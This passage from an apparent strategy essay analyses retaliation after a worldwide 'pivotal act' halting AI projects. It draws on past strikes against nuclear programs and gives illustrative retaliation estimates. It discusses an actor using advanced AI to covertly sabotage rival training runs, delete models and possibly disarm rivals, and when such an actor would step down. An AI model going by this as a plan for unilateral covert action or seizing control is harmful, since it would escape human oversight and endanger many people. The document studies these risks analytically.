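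None of the strikes on the nuclear programs of states without nuclear weapons hit a democracy, according to Fuhrmann. It is therefore unknown how voters would react to the destruction of their country's AI industry, though the American response to Pearl Harbor gives no reason to expect restraint.

### Testing the AI writers' predictions

Writers disagreed about whether, and how soon, halted parties would retaliate. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* expected every government to try to destroy the developer immediately, while Delaney thought the United States would more likely back down than risk a world war. Each prediction is partly right. Most victims avoided a wider war, but few gave up what the attacker had tried to stop. Iraq expanded its nuclear program after 1981, and Iran enriched uranium to 60% after the sabotage of 2021. A halted state may therefore refrain from attacking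 but continue its program, which neither writer predicted.

Outsiders mostly did not retaliate. After the Osirak raid, Libya wanted to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona in revenge and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither showed much interest. A worldwide AI halt would leave fewer outsiders, since nearly every government with an AI industry would have lost something.

Of the two countries targeted by unacknowledged campaigns, Iran retaliated, while Syria, which had a reactor to hide, did not visibly respond. Secrecy seems to protect an attacker when the victim would rather not know or not say what happened. But a company whose data center had just failed would want to find out why, and so would its customers.

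The third disagreement was about whether a good reason for the halt would soften the response. In past cases, a good reason sometimes persuaded third countries but hardly ever the victim. For example, Western officials came to approve of the Osirak raid, yet even the Iraqi politicians who replaced Saddam demanded compensation.

Delaney's suggestion that victims judge the attacker's own conduct fits the record better. Both Saddam and the Germans of the 1920s complained that others kept the kinds of weapons denied to them. But no attacker in the table gave up the technology it denied to others, so nobody has tested whether doing so would satisfy a victim. An actor that used AI to halt rival AI projects would have trouble giving up its own AI before the handover.

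### Hiding a halt from a billion users

Ordinary people do not use centrifuges, so Iran could lose a thousand of them without anyone outside the program noticing. But more than a billion people use AI, and if their services all stopped on the same day, nobody would believe that technical faults were the cause. The halting actor might hide its identity for a time, but it could not hide that somebody had acted.

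Sabotage limited to unreleased models would be easier to conceal. A halting actor could spoil the training of new systems and leave existing products running, so the public would notice only that progress had slowed. But the developers would look for a cause, and they would become suspicious if several rivals failed in the same way.

The users of a halted AI system would also form a constituency that no nuclear program has had. In the 2025 online survey, few Iranians said that the loss of nuclear facilities had deeply upset them. People who had lost a tool they used every day at work would probably care more, and in a democracy they could demand a response. Others, such as workers who expected AI to replace them, might welcome the halt. A government deciding whether to retaliate would have to listen to both groups.

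### Victims with nuclear weapons

None of the states in the table had nuclear weapons when the attacker halted its program. Fuhrmann finds that leaders have sometimes considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed states. Soviet leaders considered it during their 1969 border crisis with China, but did not attack. The closest example is from 1991, when Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's nuclear facility at Dimona. They missed, and Israel stayed out of the war at America's urging. One failed attack during a war Israel had not joined is almost no evidence about how a nuclear power would respond to losing a major industry.

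An actor with very advanced AI might hope to disarm its rivals before halting their AI projects. Delaney doubts this would work, because states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even a superintelligent AI would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If he is right, the danger of nuclear retaliation would begin with the halt rather than the handover.

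Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Their argument is about the attacker, but it also suggests that a government that considers its AI industry harmless would regard the industry's destruction as unprovoked, and might conclude that the attacker wanted much more than to stop AI.

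### Skills that survive the hardware

*We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that plans to destroy GPUs focus too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. History supports the objection. Japan's physicists started work on a new cyclotron before the ban on nuclear research ended, and German officers in the Soviet Union kept up their knowledge of tanks and aircraft. AI skills are even more widespread, because researchers have published many of their methods.

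Rebuilding would also become cheaper during the halt. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) argues that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors can then afford it, so controls that raise the cost delay them only for a limited time. A worldwide halt would slow some of these trends, since fewer people would be working on algorithms. But chips would keep improving for other uses, and researchers would still remember what had worked.

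AI differs from older technologies in one way that favors the halting actor. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, so deleting them would destroy some of the skill needed to rebuild as well as the equipment, whereas Iraq's centrifuges could not help design their replacements. This advantage would last only if no copies survived, which would be hard to ensure because a model fits on a few storage drives.

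These skills make rebuilding more likely than revenge for many halted parties. A state that can quietly restart its program in a few years gets back most of what it lost without an open quarrel.

### A prevented catastrophe leaves no proof

Quiet years would follow both a halt that prevented a catastrophe and one that nobody had needed, so they cannot show who was right. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this exact:

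odds after = odds before × P(no catastrophe | dangerous, halted) / P(no catastrophe | safe, halted)

Both probabilities on the right are 1 if the halt is complete, so the odds stay the same. A government that saw a 2% chance of catastrophe before the halt should still see a 2% chance after 20 quiet years. People may nonetheless treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Rendall and colleagues describe this mistake with nuclear weapons, where states see that no nuclear war has happened so far and behave as if deterrence will never fail.

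The Year 2000 problem produced a similar dispute. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and businesses and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more repairing them. When few systems failed on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the experts had exaggerated the danger. Programmers answered that the repairs had worked, but they could not show what would have happened without them. The raid on Osirak is a closer parallel, because more than 40 years later scholars still disagree about whether the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb.

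An early halt would be especially hard to justify. The attacks that delayed nuclear programs came long before a bomb was near, when an attacker has the weakest justification under international law. Stopping AI projects early might likewise be easier and kill fewer people, but the halted systems would not yet have done anything very alarming.

The halting actor could preserve some evidence by seizing models instead of destroying them. Scientists from the halted states could later test these models under guard, much as inspectors who returned to al-Kibar in 2026 learned how close the reactor had been to completion. Dangerous behavior in those tests might persuade some of them. A skeptic could still reply that the developers would have fixed the problem, and the tests could not settle the worst predictions, which concern successors that nobody had built. If the tests showed nothing dangerous,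 the halted parties would have an even stronger case for compensation.

### What states would want, and for how long

A halted state would resent its lost strength most if the halting actor kept using advanced AI. A large state would have many ways to respond, including nuclear weapons for a few states, so observers could infer more about its intentions from its choice than they could from Iraq's or Syria's restraint.

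A government whose AI program was halted would probably limit its first response. Until the handover, a careful government would gather evidence, record its losses and protect its remaining experts. Even if the first decade passed quietly, that would not mean the government had forgiven the halt.

A change of government might not end the grievance. Iraq is a better precedent than Syria because commercial AI is legal and its owners advertise it. Iraqi politicians were still discussing compensation 38 years after the raid. The wish for revenge would probably fade much sooner than the claim for compensation, especially if the two countries traded with each other or shared an enemy. Small states would have the same complaint but fewer ways to pursue it. They could still vote together in international organizations or support a larger state's claim.

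### What companies and researchers would want

AI companies would mainly want money and permission to start again. They could sue within days, but the Cuban case suggests that the actor that halted them would have more to fear from their governments than from their lawsuits. The companies' best strategy would be to persuade officials that an attack on them was an attack on the country. Pension funds and other investors that had lost money would support them.

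A company's legal claim can last until somebody pays it. Bankruptcy might not end it, because the claim passes to creditors with the company's other assets, and investors sometimes buy such claims in the hope of a settlement. A company that received fair compensation and could sell other products to the halting actor would have much less reason to pursue its claim. Its hostility might then last only a few years, about as long as it took to replace the lost income.

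The halt would threaten researchers' careers and reputations, since it would mark their life's work as a danger to humanity. Some would agree that the work was dangerous, because many AI researchers already worry about catastrophe. Those who had lost colleagues in an attack would probably be the angriest.

Researchers could do the most damage by joining a secret program. They would need a willing government, which Iraq's scientists had after 1981 and Japan's physicists lacked after 1945. A researcher's resentment could last a career of 30 or 40 years, but their skills would go out of date sooner without practice, so the risk of secret work would be greatest in the first years after the halt. Paying researchers to study AI safety might keep many of them out of secret programs, even if they stayed angry.

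### A worked estimate for one state

The formula for expected retaliation multiplies blame (*b*), remaining grievance (*g*), the chance of action (*a*) and harm (*h*). The following example uses illustrative numbers to apply it to one large state whose AI program was halted, with harm in billions of dollars.

| Situation | *b* | *g* | *a* | *h* | Expected retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the halt, under the halting actor's rule | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 4.75 |
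| Ten years later, still under its rule | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Ten years later, after the handover | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 14.25 |

Over the ten years, the state's grievance has halved, but expected retaliation has tripled because the state is now six times as likely to be able and willing to act. The grievance would have to fall to a sixth of its original strength for the handover to leave the halting actor no worse off than it was just after the halt. That would take about 26 years on the illustrative exponential curve in the section on fading grievances, or about 35 years on the power curve.

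At any given date, though, the halting actor will compare stepping down with staying on. In this example, stepping down multiplies expected retaliation by six however long the actor waits, because *g* is the same whether it steps down or stays on. If continued rule causes no new grievances, waiting shrinks the absolute gap from 23.75 at the time of the halt to about 11.9 after ten years. An actor that waits for the danger to disappear may therefore never step down.

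Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the result. Which factor matters most therefore depends on how widely each could vary. The next table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, starting from the result of 14.25 after the handover.

| Factor | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 15 |
| Remaining grievance | 0.2 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 25.7 |
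| Chance of action | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Harm | 10 | 1.4 | 1,000 | 142.5 |

Blame matters least, since it is already close to 1 and is hard to lower when the halt is worldwide. The chance of action varies more than the grievance does, and the halting actor can influence it. If a trade agreement or security pact gave the halted state enough to lose that *a* fell from 0.3 to 0.1, expected retaliation would return to 4.75, even if the grievance stayed the same.

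Harm has by far the widest range, from a lawsuit to a nuclear war. If the same state might also launch a nuclear attack that would do $100 trillion of damage, with *a* at one in a thousand, that alone would add 47.5 to the total, more than three times as much as all its other retaliation. At one in ten thousand, it would add 4.75. We can't tell which chance is closer to the truth from ten cases, none of which involved a halted state that had nuclear weapons.
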